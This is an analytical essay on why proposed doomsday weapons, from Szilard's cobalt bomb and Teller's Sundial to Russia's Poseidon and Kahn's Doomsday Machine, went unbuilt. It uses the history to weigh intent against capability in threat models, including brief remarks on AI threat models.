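# Why proposed doomsday weapons went unbuilt, and what this says about intent in threat models

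## Intent, capability and what counts as a doomsday weapon

A doomsday weapon is a device or system whose builders or users intend or expect it to kill all or nearly all humans if used. Physicists and strategists have described such weapons since 1950. There is no public record of a state building one for that purpose, although several states have had the scientists, money and weapons programmes to make a serious attempt. A few groups and individuals have wanted to destroy humanity but have had almost none of these resources. In *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could end the human species, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude that "their ambition has historically vastly outweighed their capability".

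A deliberate end of the world needs someone who both wants it and can attempt it, and so far those with the wish and those with the ability have been different actors. The states with the ability may never have wanted a doomsday weapon, may have wanted something close to one and obtained it under another name, or may have been less able than the physicists supposed. Which explanation is right also matters for threat models of artificial intelligence, which are structured accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what route and how likely each step is. The people who write them have to decide how much weight to put on what a system is disposed to do, and how much on what it could do.

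### Extinction, collapse and mass killing

"Mean or expect" covers two states of mind, and either is enough. If a government builds a system only to frighten an enemy and hopes never to use it, but expects that its use would kill everyone, the system is a doomsday weapon. An arsenal doesn't qualify if its owners expect it to kill hundreds of millions of people and no more, even if scientists later calculate that this estimate was badly wrong. Classifying a weapon therefore requires some knowledge of what its builders intended or believed, as well as its physics.

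Killing "nearly all" humans is different from causing extinction. An event that killed 99 percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive now would leave 80 million, slightly fewer than live in Germany, and the species might well recover. An omnicidal aim is the death of all humans, but some people usually called omnicidal did not aim to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a radical environmental group called RISE, which sought to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small cadre of its own. A definition that required total extinction would exclude RISE, which seems wrong for a group that wanted almost everyone dead.

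Civilisational collapse is a different outcome, in which states, industry and organised trade fail across the world but large numbers of people survive. In Kallenborn and Ackerman's reading, this would have satisfied Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber. Their category of "existential terrorism" covers extinction, global collapse, and anything so close to either that the difference does not matter. That suits a study of how much harm a small group could do, but when analysing weapons it is better to separate the outcomes, because what an actor wants to preserve limits the means it will accept. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves point out that RISE would have had no use for a method that left the Earth uninhabitable.

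Finally, even enormous mass killing can fall far short of both. A nuclear explosion in New York would be a catastrophe for the city but would not threaten the species, except through some long chain of later events. The scale of an attack is also poor evidence of the attacker's aim. The leader of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had come to believe that the group must bring on the apocalypse, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands.

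### Two formulas

Security analysts commonly express the relation between wanting and being able as a product:

Threat = Intent × Capability

Intent here is an actor's purpose of bringing an outcome about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Capability is what the actor could bring about if it tried, given its knowledge, resources and access. A current statement of the formula appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security from a think tank that veterans of the first atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The report came out in May 2026 and places the formula inside a wider one:

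Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence means the harm that follows. The wider formula is standard in American government practice; FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, presents it as a widely used approach. Substituting the first formula into the second gives risk as the product of intent, capability, vulnerability and consequence. Vulnerability and consequence hardly vary for a doomsday weapon, because by definition it would harm nearly all of humanity and, if it worked as its builders expected, leave few people with any protection. Almost all the remaining dispute is about intent and capability.

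The shorter formula seems to go back to a 1958 paper on armaments and international tension by the political scientist J. David Singer. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it there after years of hearing it as an adage among defence analysts. Singer wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". It described how threatening one state looks to another, and both inputs were guesses by the state that felt threatened. Later users dropped "perception" and "estimated", which turned the formula into a statement about how dangerous a state is.

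Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted states to hand their weapons over to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. In his formula, a perceived threat falls to zero if either the capability or the intent is removed. Greenhough observes that the Cold War ended through the removal of intent, when the Soviet Union fell with its weapons still in existence. This is a fair point about perception but a weaker one about danger, since thousands of warheads remained and intent can return.

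Multiplying intent by capability makes sense if both are probabilities. If intent is the chance that an actor tries to cause a given harm, and capability is the chance that it succeeds if it tries, then their product is the chance that the actor causes the harm. The product is zero if the actor will never try or cannot succeed, however large the other factor is. Adding the two would instead assign a substantial threat to a person with murderous wishes but no means of acting on them, and to a friendly government with a large arsenal.

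On this reading, which multiplies capability by intent, doomsday weapons went unbuilt because one of the two was always about zero. The states able to build them had almost no intent to do so, and the groups that wanted mass destruction had almost no capability. These two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. A group that tries and fails gives observers some measure of what it could do. When a state never tries, its capability is untested and observers have to infer its lack of intent from the fact that nothing happened, which is the same fact that the lack of intent is supposed to explain.

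Rating intent as zero can also hide a small risk that matters when the harm is this large. Analysts who do so usually mean that they have found no sign of intent. If the chance that someone kills all 8 billion people in a given year is one in a million, the expected number of deaths that year is 8,000 rather than zero. No intelligence service could tell a one-in-a-million chance from no chance by watching.

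### When the factors depend on one another

Multiplying works well for floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the three-factor formula back at least to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. The threat is the flow of water, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails under that flow, and the consequence is the damage behind it. Engineers can estimate each from records and physics, and the river does not rise because someone has neglected a levee. (Intent plays no part here, so the formula for threat cannot be a general one. Applied to a river, it would give zero.)

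Attackers respond to neglect. This is the core of Cox's (2008) objection in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, an article about the methods US agencies used to decide which sites to protect against terrorists. Cox argues that the formula can mislead the people who allocate defences because it does not adjust for correlations among its factors. In an invented example, two warehouses hold goods of equal value. Warehouse A has a guard on half of all nights, and thieves can see whether the guard is there. On guarded nights, the chance of an attempted burglary is 0.1 and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.2. On unguarded nights, these chances are 0.7 and 0.8. At Warehouse B, both chances are 0.5 every night.

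| | Average chance of an attempt | Average chance that an attempt succeeds | Product of the averages | True chance of a burglary per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Warehouse B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The formula wrongly ranks B as a greater risk than A because it leaves out the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is 0.09 for warehouse A.

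The risk analyst Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, answered this objection by saying that toy examples prove nothing about real terrorism analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. That is logically correct, but it leaves open how often the error is large in practice. They also argued, more fundamentally, that an adversary who learns where analysts expect an attack can strike somewhere else, so an estimate of intent may become false because someone made it. Cox proposes a two-stage model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

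The National Research Council took a position between the two camps. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to break down risk, but judged that simply multiplying them was inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism, where they influence one another. Analysts can in principle estimate each factor conditionally on the others and still multiply, but a product does not easily capture the feedback from one choice to the next. The Federation of American Scientists took a similar view in 2026, calling the formula a heuristic, "not a literal equation".

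Intent and capability depend on each other in the same way. An actor that wants a weapon has a reason to acquire the means of making it, so intent can raise capability over time, and having the means may also change what the actor wants. In the record of doomsday weapons, however, intent and capability seem to be negatively correlated across actors. Consider a sample of one state, with capability 1 and intent 0, and one apocalyptic cult, with capability 0 and intent 1. Average capability and average intent are each a half, so an analyst who looked only at how common each factor is would estimate the threat at a quarter, even though neither actor poses any threat.

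How reassuring this is depends on why intent and capability have stayed separate. A state with large laboratories also has a population, a territory and a government that hopes to outlive the next war, all of which give it lasting reasons not to want everyone dead. If those reasons explain the separation, it should last as long as only states have the means. If the few people who would use such weapons have been held back only by the expense, cheaper technology could end the separation.

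### Four ways to stand towards a harm

Both formulas treat intent as a single quantity that an actor has more or less of. This fits nuclear history poorly, because the people who planned for enormous numbers of deaths mostly did not want them in any ordinary sense. An actor can relate to a harm in at least four ways.

A man who slashes his neighbour's tyres wants them flat, whether he does it out of spite or to stop the neighbour from getting to work. The flat tyres are part of his plan, which fails if the knife doesn't go in. This is the plain case of intent, and it includes the apocalyptic believer who wants the present world destroyed only as a step towards a better one.

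A conditional intent is the purpose of doing something only if another party acts first. A parent has one when they tell a child that the television goes off if there is any more hitting. The parent would much rather leave the television on, and the threat works best if nobody ever has to carry it out. Nuclear deterrence has this form. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes it as depending on the harm that one side can inflict and on how likely the other side believes that harm to be. These are Singer's two factors from the threatened side's point of view, and deterrence can misfire when the two sides disagree about either. It can also fail when the threatened party wants what was meant as a punishment, which is a serious problem if that party hopes for an apocalypse. Outsiders find it hard to tell a conditional intent from a bluff, and sometimes the person making the threat may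 not know which it is.

With delegated intent, one party sets the purpose in advance and another person or a machine carries it out. For example, a father cuts his son out of his will, and after his death an executor pays the money to someone else. The executor may think this unkind and still do it. The intent behind the harm lies in the father's decision, which he made years earlier and could have reversed at any time before he died. Delegation is often conditional, as when an order to retaliate takes effect only after an attack. The Federation of American Scientists notes that delegating decisions to AI systems makes intent harder to read, because observers must infer it from outputs they may misunderstand.

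The last relation is the foreseen side effect, a harm that the actor expects but does not aim at. A builder who starts drilling at seven in the morning knows that the noise will wake the street, but if every neighbour slept through it, the work would still go exactly as planned. This is how the builder differs from the man with the knife. The difference does not excuse the harm, but it matters to the formula. If intent covers only the harms that someone wants, a war plan whose planners expect it to kill a third of humanity as a by-product of destroying military targets scores zero for intent to kill those people, and the calculated threat to them is therefore also zero.

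The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in the 1980s, and the Federation of American Scientists applies it to AI. According to the theory, small failures in a complex and tightly connected system can combine into a disaster without malice or even negligence. Such a disaster would not show up in any estimate of intent, however broad.

When the actor is an AI system, researchers can try to measure two things in place of intent. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system's behaviour can be explained by its choosing actions that bring about some outcome. Propensity is how often the system does a given thing when it has the ability and the occasion. Critics of recent AI experiments, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, are concerned with propensity when they ask researchers to separate showing that a model can behave badly from showing that it is likely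 to do so unprompted in real use.

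## The cobalt bomb and the unlimited hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would try to develop a hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. On 26 February the NBC radio network broadcast an unscripted discussion of the decision by four scientists. One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, told listeners that a government could adapt hydrogen bombs to kill everybody on Earth. He did not want anyone to build such a weapon, which later became known as the cobalt bomb.

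### Szilard's broadcast

Szilard had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic research in 1939. The other speakers on the programme, the University of Chicago Round Table, were Hans Bethe, who had directed theoretical physics at the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos; the physicist Frederick Seitz; and the chemist Harrison Brown, who asked most of the questions. In the transcript, Bethe, Brown and colleagues' *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Szilard says he wanted the discussion because Truman had announced that the country would make hydrogen bombs without explaining what that meant, and the newspapers had printed a mixture of true and false statements.

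The four first discussed blast. Szilard thought a general dispersal of the cities would mean moving thirty to sixty million people. Brown asked whether dispersal would help if an enemy used hydrogen bombs to spread radioactivity instead, and Szilard said it would not help at all.

Bethe said that if enough ordinary hydrogen bombs exploded, they might poison the air so badly that life became impossible. Szilard agreed, but thought this would take a very large number of bombs. He had in mind a bomb designed to produce dangerous, lasting radioactivity that would settle over the whole planet as dust. Someone would have to cause Szilard's catastrophe on purpose, whereas Bethe's would be a foreseen side effect of fighting a war.

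Szilard then raised an objection himself when he asked, "Who would want to kill everybody on earth?" He answered that a state might gain a great deal by threatening to. In his example, America is about to defeat Russia after a ten-year war. The Russians announce that they will detonate their bombs and kill everybody if the Americans come any further, and the Americans have to stop. Brown asked whether any nation would really do this rather than accept defeat. Szilard did not know whether the Russians or his own country would, but he thought that both might threaten to, and he asked who would risk ignoring the threat. This is a conditional intent, and it works even if nobody can tell whether it is a bluff. The strategist Herman Kahn later made a similar device famous as the Doomsday Machine.

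Brown also asked whether a country could use the same method to kill only its enemies. Szilard said that this would take far fewer bombs, but an attacker who could not deliver them would have to rely on the wind to carry the radioactivity, and nobody yet knew whether that was possible. Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that it would be easier to kill all the people in the world than some of them, and Szilard agreed. This makes the weapon unattractive to most governments at war, since they want to be among the survivors.

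None of the others disputed Szilard's physics on air. Brown closed by saying they agreed that radioactivity could destroy all or most life on Earth if the hydrogen bomb worked. In 1950 it was far from certain that it would, and Bethe had already warned that nobody had settled how to make one and that making one might be impossible.

They differed more over policy. Seitz described a large group of scientists who wanted faster weapons development so that the United States could negotiate from strength, and Szilard replied that many scientists could not see what they were bargaining for. Bethe and Seitz had recently joined ten other physicists in a statement that asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first and called the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations". Szilard said the statement's sentiment impressed him more than its logic. He recalled that Americans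 had agreed in 1939 that bombing cities was wrong, but had ended the war by bombing them on a vast scale. Scientists who distrusted Russia, he said, were therefore also asking, "To what extent can we trust ourselves?"

This suggests that he described a weapon he opposed because he believed the country had "leaped before we thought" and wanted the public to see what might follow. Bethe worried that once the armed forces had built their plans around the new bomb, as they had with the atomic bomb, nobody would be able to remove it.

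Publicizing an especially destructive idea can help someone who was searching for one, even if the idea was never secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Szilard understood the danger better than most people, having tried with limited success in the 1930s to persuade other physicists to keep their results to themselves. The broadcast probably did little harm of this kind. Brown noted that the calculation needed only public information, and the American and Soviet governments had both taken up radioactive weapons already.

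The scientist James Arnold examined the claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1950, and the physicist W. H. Clark wrote about weapons of this kind in the same magazine in 1961. According to Time, Clark concluded that the human race would survive, "though it will be a close thing", because some people could shelter for long enough to begin again. He thought that killing everyone would take a major effort by one or both of the great powers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that a bomb of this kind may be beyond present abilities.

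Clark's verdict doesn't rule out a doomsday weapon, because a weapon that killed everyone except a few people in deep shelters would still be one. Ord goes further and doubts whether anyone could make such a weapon at all.

### The advisers who said no

Truman's decision went against the advice of the government's scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, had held a special meeting on 29 and 30 October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test. The Commission wanted to know whether the country would use the hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super, if it could build one, and how useful it would be compared with existing American atomic bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members attended.

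The government declassified almost all of the committee's report in 1974, and the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, quoted it at length in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The members wrote that once the bomb worked, only the need to deliver it would limit its power. They could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs.

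All eight hoped that the world could avoid the weapon, and all thought an all-out effort wrong at that moment. Six of them signed an annex by James Conant, the president of Harvard, arguing that the United States should never produce it. They wrote that using the Super would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that a bomb with no upper limit "might become a weapon of genocide". They also feared that the radioactivity from only a few very large bombs might have global effects. They thought the dangers outweighed any military advantage, and that if the Soviet Union built and used a Super, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its atomic bombs. Finally, they saw a chance to set limits on total war by example.

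The Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the public so. They also proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon either. They thought that even without inspections, the United States would very probably detect a test by a state that broke its pledge, and that it would still have its atomic bombs.

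The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report it recommended more work on atomic bombs, especially for use on the battlefield, and supported research into the physics that the Super depended on. Its members' views also changed over time. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi readily endorsed the Super during the war, turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945, supported work on it from 1947, and turned against it again in the autumn of 1949. Even then, Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did. The moral objection was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but it did not reliably predict what the same people would advise two years later.

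Supporters of the Super, most persistently the physicist Edward Teller, answered that the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, so giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best. They also argued that developing it was morally no different from developing any other weapon. Truman sided with them. The United States tested its first device of this type in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. The American device released ten megatons of energy, equal to ten million tons of TNT.

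York later argued that restraint would have been safe because, even if the Soviets had tested a Super first, the United States would have had enough large atomic bombs to protect itself. He also thought a Soviet programme would probably have taken longer without an American test to learn from. He admitted that the chance of a lasting agreement to forgo the weapon was much less than even. If he was right, the committee's military argument was sound but did not change the outcome, because the people who accepted it did not have the power to decide.

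### Bombs with no use

Once physicists had worked out how to make a hydrogen bomb, there was no obvious limit to how large one could be. Teller had thought about extremely large weapons years earlier. In *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, Wellerstein (2012) retells a colleague's story that Teller kept a list of imaginary nuclear weapons on a blackboard at Los Alamos during the Second World War. For the largest, he gave the method of delivery as "Backyard". The colleague explained that "there was no use carting it anywhere" because the weapon would probably kill everyone on Earth.

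In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, reached fifteen megatons, far more than its designers had expected, and its fallout forced the evacuation of inhabited atolls downwind. That July, according to an account on History News Network, Teller told a secret meeting of the General Advisory Committee that Livermore was working on two much larger designs, Gnomon at 1,000 megatons and Sundial at 10,000 megatons. Sundial would have had more than six hundred times the yield of Bravo.

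The committee was unimpressed. According to We Are The Mighty, a popular military site, it objected that nobody could use such a bomb without killing millions of civilians, and that even an explosion in the middle of the Soviet Union would poison large parts of Western Europe and perhaps the United States. The members backed Livermore's work on small battlefield weapons instead. Their first objection is moral as well as military. The second is chiefly military and political, since a country gains little by contaminating itself and the allies it has promised to defend. The summary includes neither cost nor delivery, though it is hard to see how anyone could have carried the bomb to a target.

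Sundial also shows why size alone does not make a doomsday weapon. Teller may have wanted only what he called "much bigger bangs". Sundial meets the definition only if he or the government expected it to kill all or nearly all humans. The item on his blackboard, which had no military purpose, does meet the definition.

The Soviet Union exploded a larger bomb than the United States did. On 30 October 1961 a Soviet bomber dropped a bomb of about fifty megatons, a two-hundredth of Sundial's yield, over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. *An Unearthly Spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) calls it the largest and most powerful bomb ever created. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design it and later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, recalled in his memoirs that he had worried afterwards about how the armed forces could deliver such a weapon. He thought of a giant torpedo that a submarine could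 launch at enemy ports, and accepted that it would kill a great many people.

One of the first people Sakharov told was a rear admiral, Pyotr Fomin. Fomin replied that sailors were used to fighting an armed enemy in open battle, and that he found the idea of mass murder on this scale repulsive. Sakharov wrote that he felt ashamed and never discussed the project with anyone again. Fomin's objection was moral, and it also reflected a naval officer's idea of his profession. Sakharov had proposed the torpedo to solve the problem of delivery, so that was not a reason to reject it. The story comes from one man's memory, though, and because Sakharov dropped the idea before it reached the government, it doesn't show what the government would have decided.

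### Why the radiological programmes ended

Governments did fund radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, usually to cause casualties in an area or make it unusable. None of the known programmes aimed to kill everyone, but they are the nearest thing to Szilard's idea that states have developed and tested, so it is useful to know why states gave them up. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter, in *Death Dust* (2020), compared the two largest programmes, those of the United States and the Soviet Union.

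The American government's interest in radiological weapons began in May 1941, when a committee on uranium listed radioactive materials scattered from aircraft as one possible military use of atomic fission. The programme that followed included weapons tests. In a later book, also called *Death Dust*, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues describe how the programme's scientific advocates won over some important military specialists but failed to persuade the armed services, Congress or the White House. They had trouble producing the weapons and could not name a compelling mission for them. Chemical weapons and the growing nuclear arsenal competed for the same money and had stronger claims to it. American intelligence also knew little about the Soviet programme, so the advocates could not point to Soviet competition, an argument that had worked very well for the hydrogen bomb.

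The Soviet programme began in 1947, lasted about ten years and tested prototypes. It had senior supporters of a kind that the American programme never had, but they were gone by 1958. Potter and colleagues also give weight to changes in perceived threats, competition from chemical and nuclear weapons, and bureaucratic resistance, and a little to concern for health and safety. Britain lost interest at about the time of its first nuclear test in 1952. Iraq tested three prototypes in the 1980s and then abandoned its programme. The historians found no evidence that any state has ever deployed a radiological weapon.

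Morality played little part in this history. In an interview with Kaplan about their article, Meyer, Bidgood and Potter attributed the decline of both major programmes to technical difficulties, poor military value compared with the alternatives, and little fear of what the other side was doing. States preferred nuclear and chemical weapons, which were also built to kill on a large scale, and might have chosen differently if the alternatives had been different. The three also warn that past restraint does not guarantee that states will stay uninterested.

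### Poseidon

Russia has revived the idea of a giant nuclear torpedo. Poseidon is an unmanned, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead over intercontinental distances. President Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports that he justified it by America's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences and by the defences America had built since, which a torpedo would pass beneath.

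On 29 October 2025 Putin said that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before, according to AFP's *Putin Defies Trump With Second Nuclear Weapons Test in Days* (2025). He said that, for the first time, a submarine had launched the vehicle and the vehicle's reactor had then run for a while. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) cites a Defense Intelligence Agency statement that Russia tested the system in 2025, but it also quotes an American commander who that year still spoke of what would happen "if" Russia fielded it.

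The submarine meant to carry Poseidon, the *Khabarovsk*, is years late. Russia began building it in 2014 and planned to have it in service by 2020. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that it first put to sea on 17 August 2026, citing Russian military blogs rather than an official announcement. The *Khabarovsk* is the first of three planned boats.

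By late October 2026 the torpedo's tests were still under way. Experts interviewed by the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试*, 2026). Such dates deserve some caution, because Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, find that parts of Russia's nuclear modernisation are running much more slowly than planned. Their table of the country's forces, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, has no separate entry for Poseidon. The project does not seem to lack money or political attention. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Putin as far more interested in new systems such as this one than in the delayed modernisation of the older forces.

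The common claim that Poseidon will carry a cobalt bomb is unconfirmed. If true, it would be the first known attempt to build something like Szilard's weapon. Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) notes that few details are public and describes a weapon that could leave coastal cities uninhabitable. Potter and colleagues refer to an especially toxic radioactive payload, and Meyer, Bidgood and Potter worry about what they see as Russian interest in maximising contamination. These accounts are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they do not establish what the warhead contains.

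According to Nilsen, Poseidon is nicknamed a "doomsday weapon" because of when Russia would use it, in a second strike after the opening exchange of a nuclear war. A weapon that destroys an enemy's coast could kill tens of millions of people without killing nearly everyone, and any intent Russia has declared for using it is conditional. On present evidence, Poseidon is not a doomsday weapon in the sense used here.

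### Possible, buildable and funded

Saying that the world "could" build a doomsday weapon may mean that the weapon is physically possible, that it is buildable, or that someone has a funded programme to build it. A weapon is physically possible if nothing in nature rules it out, and buildable if a particular actor has the knowledge, people, materials and time to make it work. Capability means buildability, so it depends on the actor. A bomb that the United States could build in ten years may be permanently out of reach for a small group.

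| Proposal | Physically possible? | Buildable? | Funded programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's bomb | Disputed: Clark expected some survivors | By a great power at most, and perhaps not even now | None known |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes, shown in 1952 | Yes, at high priority from 1950 |
| Sundial | Probably | Never shown | Design work at Livermore |
| Sakharov's torpedo | Probably | Never shown | None known for his version |
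| Radiological weapons | Yes | Prototypes tested | Yes, the two largest ending in the 1950s |
| Poseidon | Yes | Vehicle tested in 2025 | Yes, still in testing |

Only Szilard's bomb was intended as a doomsday weapon. It was also the proposal least likely to be buildable, and no programme to build it is known. The table cannot show whether nobody tried because nobody wanted it or because it looked too difficult.

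Even physical possibility can be hard to judge from calculations. Galison and Bernstein recount that in 1942 Teller's first rough equations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the Earth's crust, which would have made it a doomsday weapon by accident. More realistic calculations that summer ruled this out.

Whether a weapon can be built is even harder to judge, because often nobody can know until someone has tried. The General Advisory Committee wrote in 1949 that no experiment short of an actual test would add much to its confidence in any design for the Super. When Truman ordered the programme, nobody had a design that worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one about a year later, while preparing tests for that programme. The decision to try therefore came before much of the capability and helped produce it. Nobody is known to have decided to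 try building Szilard's bomb, so estimates of whether a state could build one still rest on calculation.

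## The Doomsday Machine as a deterrent, and the arsenals compared with it

Szilard told radio listeners in 1950 that a state might gain a great deal by threatening to kill everyone. Ten years later, in *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn described an ideal machine for making that threat and explained why no government should buy it. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and the book grew out of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1959. It sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's work. Kahn (1960) made much the same argument in *The Arms Race and Its Hazards*, an article for the journal *Daedalus*.

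### Kahn's machine and the six tests

Kahn asked readers to imagine a ten-billion-dollar device built to destroy the earth. Its owners connect it to a computer linked to sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets off the device without a human order, and everyone dies. Nobody can stop it. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be killing himself as well as his people. Kahn stressed this because most deterrents threaten populations rather than the people who make decisions.

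He did not think such a machine existed, and said the weapons of 1960 were not "even close" to being one. In a note to the article, he guessed that a well-supported project begun in 1960 might produce one, or something close to it, by 1970, for between ten and a hundred billion dollars. He thought some especially well-prepared people might still survive it.

Kahn then listed six qualities a deterrent should have and compared the machine with the weapons the United States owned or was planning.

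| A deterrent should be | How the Doomsday Machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As well as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | Very well: an enemy could hardly destroy it in time, and no official could lose his nerve |
| Persuasive | Very well: even simple-minded people can understand what it does |
| Cheap | Probably well, compared with existing spending on weapons |
| Not accident-prone | Better than existing systems, but still not well enough |
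| Controllable | It fails |

A doomsday machine would be less prone to accidents than submarines, missile fields and bombers on airborne alert. Those systems are complicated and widely dispersed, while a single simple device has few places where something can go wrong, and its owners can watch all of them. Kahn still thought the chance of accidental or unauthorised triggering would be too high to accept. He also thought the machine would be cheap compared with the rest of the arsenal but expensive enough for budget officials to examine it closely, and he was sure it would not pass their review.

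Kahn's decisive objection was the lack of control. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, an abridged reprint of the book's chapter published in 2014, explains that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with a human operator would address only the second problem, because a failure would still kill everyone. Kahn doubted that the United States, NATO or even the Soviet Union would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. Human control would also make the machine a weaker deterrent, since the operator might feel pity or give in to a counter-threat.

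A military briefer could make the machine look better than any alternative by mentioning only the first five qualities, and Kahn suspected that people were defending real weapons in the same way. If the machine was unacceptable, he argued, then either some of the systems under discussion were unacceptable too or strategists were talking about them wrongly. He thought both were very likely true.

Kahn had once worried that discussing the Doomsday Machine would lead some enthusiastic colonel to issue a formal requirement for it. After two years of briefings, he reported that almost everyone rejected the idea. Senior officers thought the device looked unprofessional and saw in it, in a way, the threat of a fourth armed service. Senior civilians liked it even less. The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who cared only about making deterrence as effective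 as possible. Kahn found this disquieting but expected the cost to stop them.

Officials' remarks in a briefing about an imaginary machine are weak evidence of what they would do under pressure. Kahn could easily imagine a country in a crisis desperately wishing it had bought one. In that case, he relied on the machine taking so long to design and build that the crisis would end first. That delay is a limit on capability, and it would have protected the world even if a country had briefly intended to build the machine.

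Moral and political objections aside, Kahn thought the two superpowers would not build the machine mainly because both were broadly satisfied with the existing order, the United States because it had so much and the Soviet Union partly because it expected to get much more without taking excessive risks. He was less sure about a state like Germany in 1933, rich and technically advanced but desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything. He thought such states might become the most important part of the problem within ten to thirty years. Such a state would more likely use the machine to deter attack while it bullied its neighbours than threaten annihilation to get its way. He named China as the leading candidate. Fifty years later, Wohlstetter judged that China had turned out better than Kahn feared, and thought Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fitted Kahn's description.

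### Two variants

The basic machine responds only to a direct nuclear attack. The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the threat to lesser offences. Its computer receives detailed information about world affairs, and its owners publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviet Union must not do. If the computer detects a violation, the machine destroys the world.

Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to mock the idea that a clear enough threat solves everything. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code of forbidden acts, and each code would presumably begin by forbidding the other side from having a machine. Even if the Americans published first and the Soviets gave way, the code would have to define every forbidden act unambiguously, which Kahn thought impossible. The first disagreement over what a rule meant would end the world. Many people would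 also regard building any doomsday machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, and some would think it worse than an attack because it might kill more people.

In a magazine extract from the same period, Kahn also argued that threats of world annihilation are a bad way to deter anything less than an attack on one's own country, because neither enemies nor allies will believe them, even if the government is sincere. An automatic machine might make the threat believable, but only by leaving the government unable to overlook a minor or doubtful offence.

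In the Homicide Pact Machine, which the *Daedalus* article calls the Suicide Pact Machine, each superpower is ready to destroy the other and neither effectively protects its own population. If deterrence fails, both are automatically destroyed. This is not a doomsday weapon, because the pact covers only the two superpowers, and Kahn accepted that humanitarians and neutral countries should prefer it to one. Its main attraction for policymakers was that they would be killed by the enemy's weapons rather than by their own. Kahn found the arrangement dangerous because it had stopped seeming bizarre. He wrote that NATO had half-intentionally followed such a policy and that the United States had recently come very close to adopting it officially. Strategists later called a version of it mutual assured destruction.

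Kahn's objection to killing bystanders applied to more than the Doomsday Machine, which would kill everyone. In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn wrote that Americans should not threaten countries outside the conflict with near annihilation "because of our quarrel with the Russians". He thought that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people felt they had no part in the quarrel but shared the world it endangered.

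### Wanting the threat without wanting the deaths

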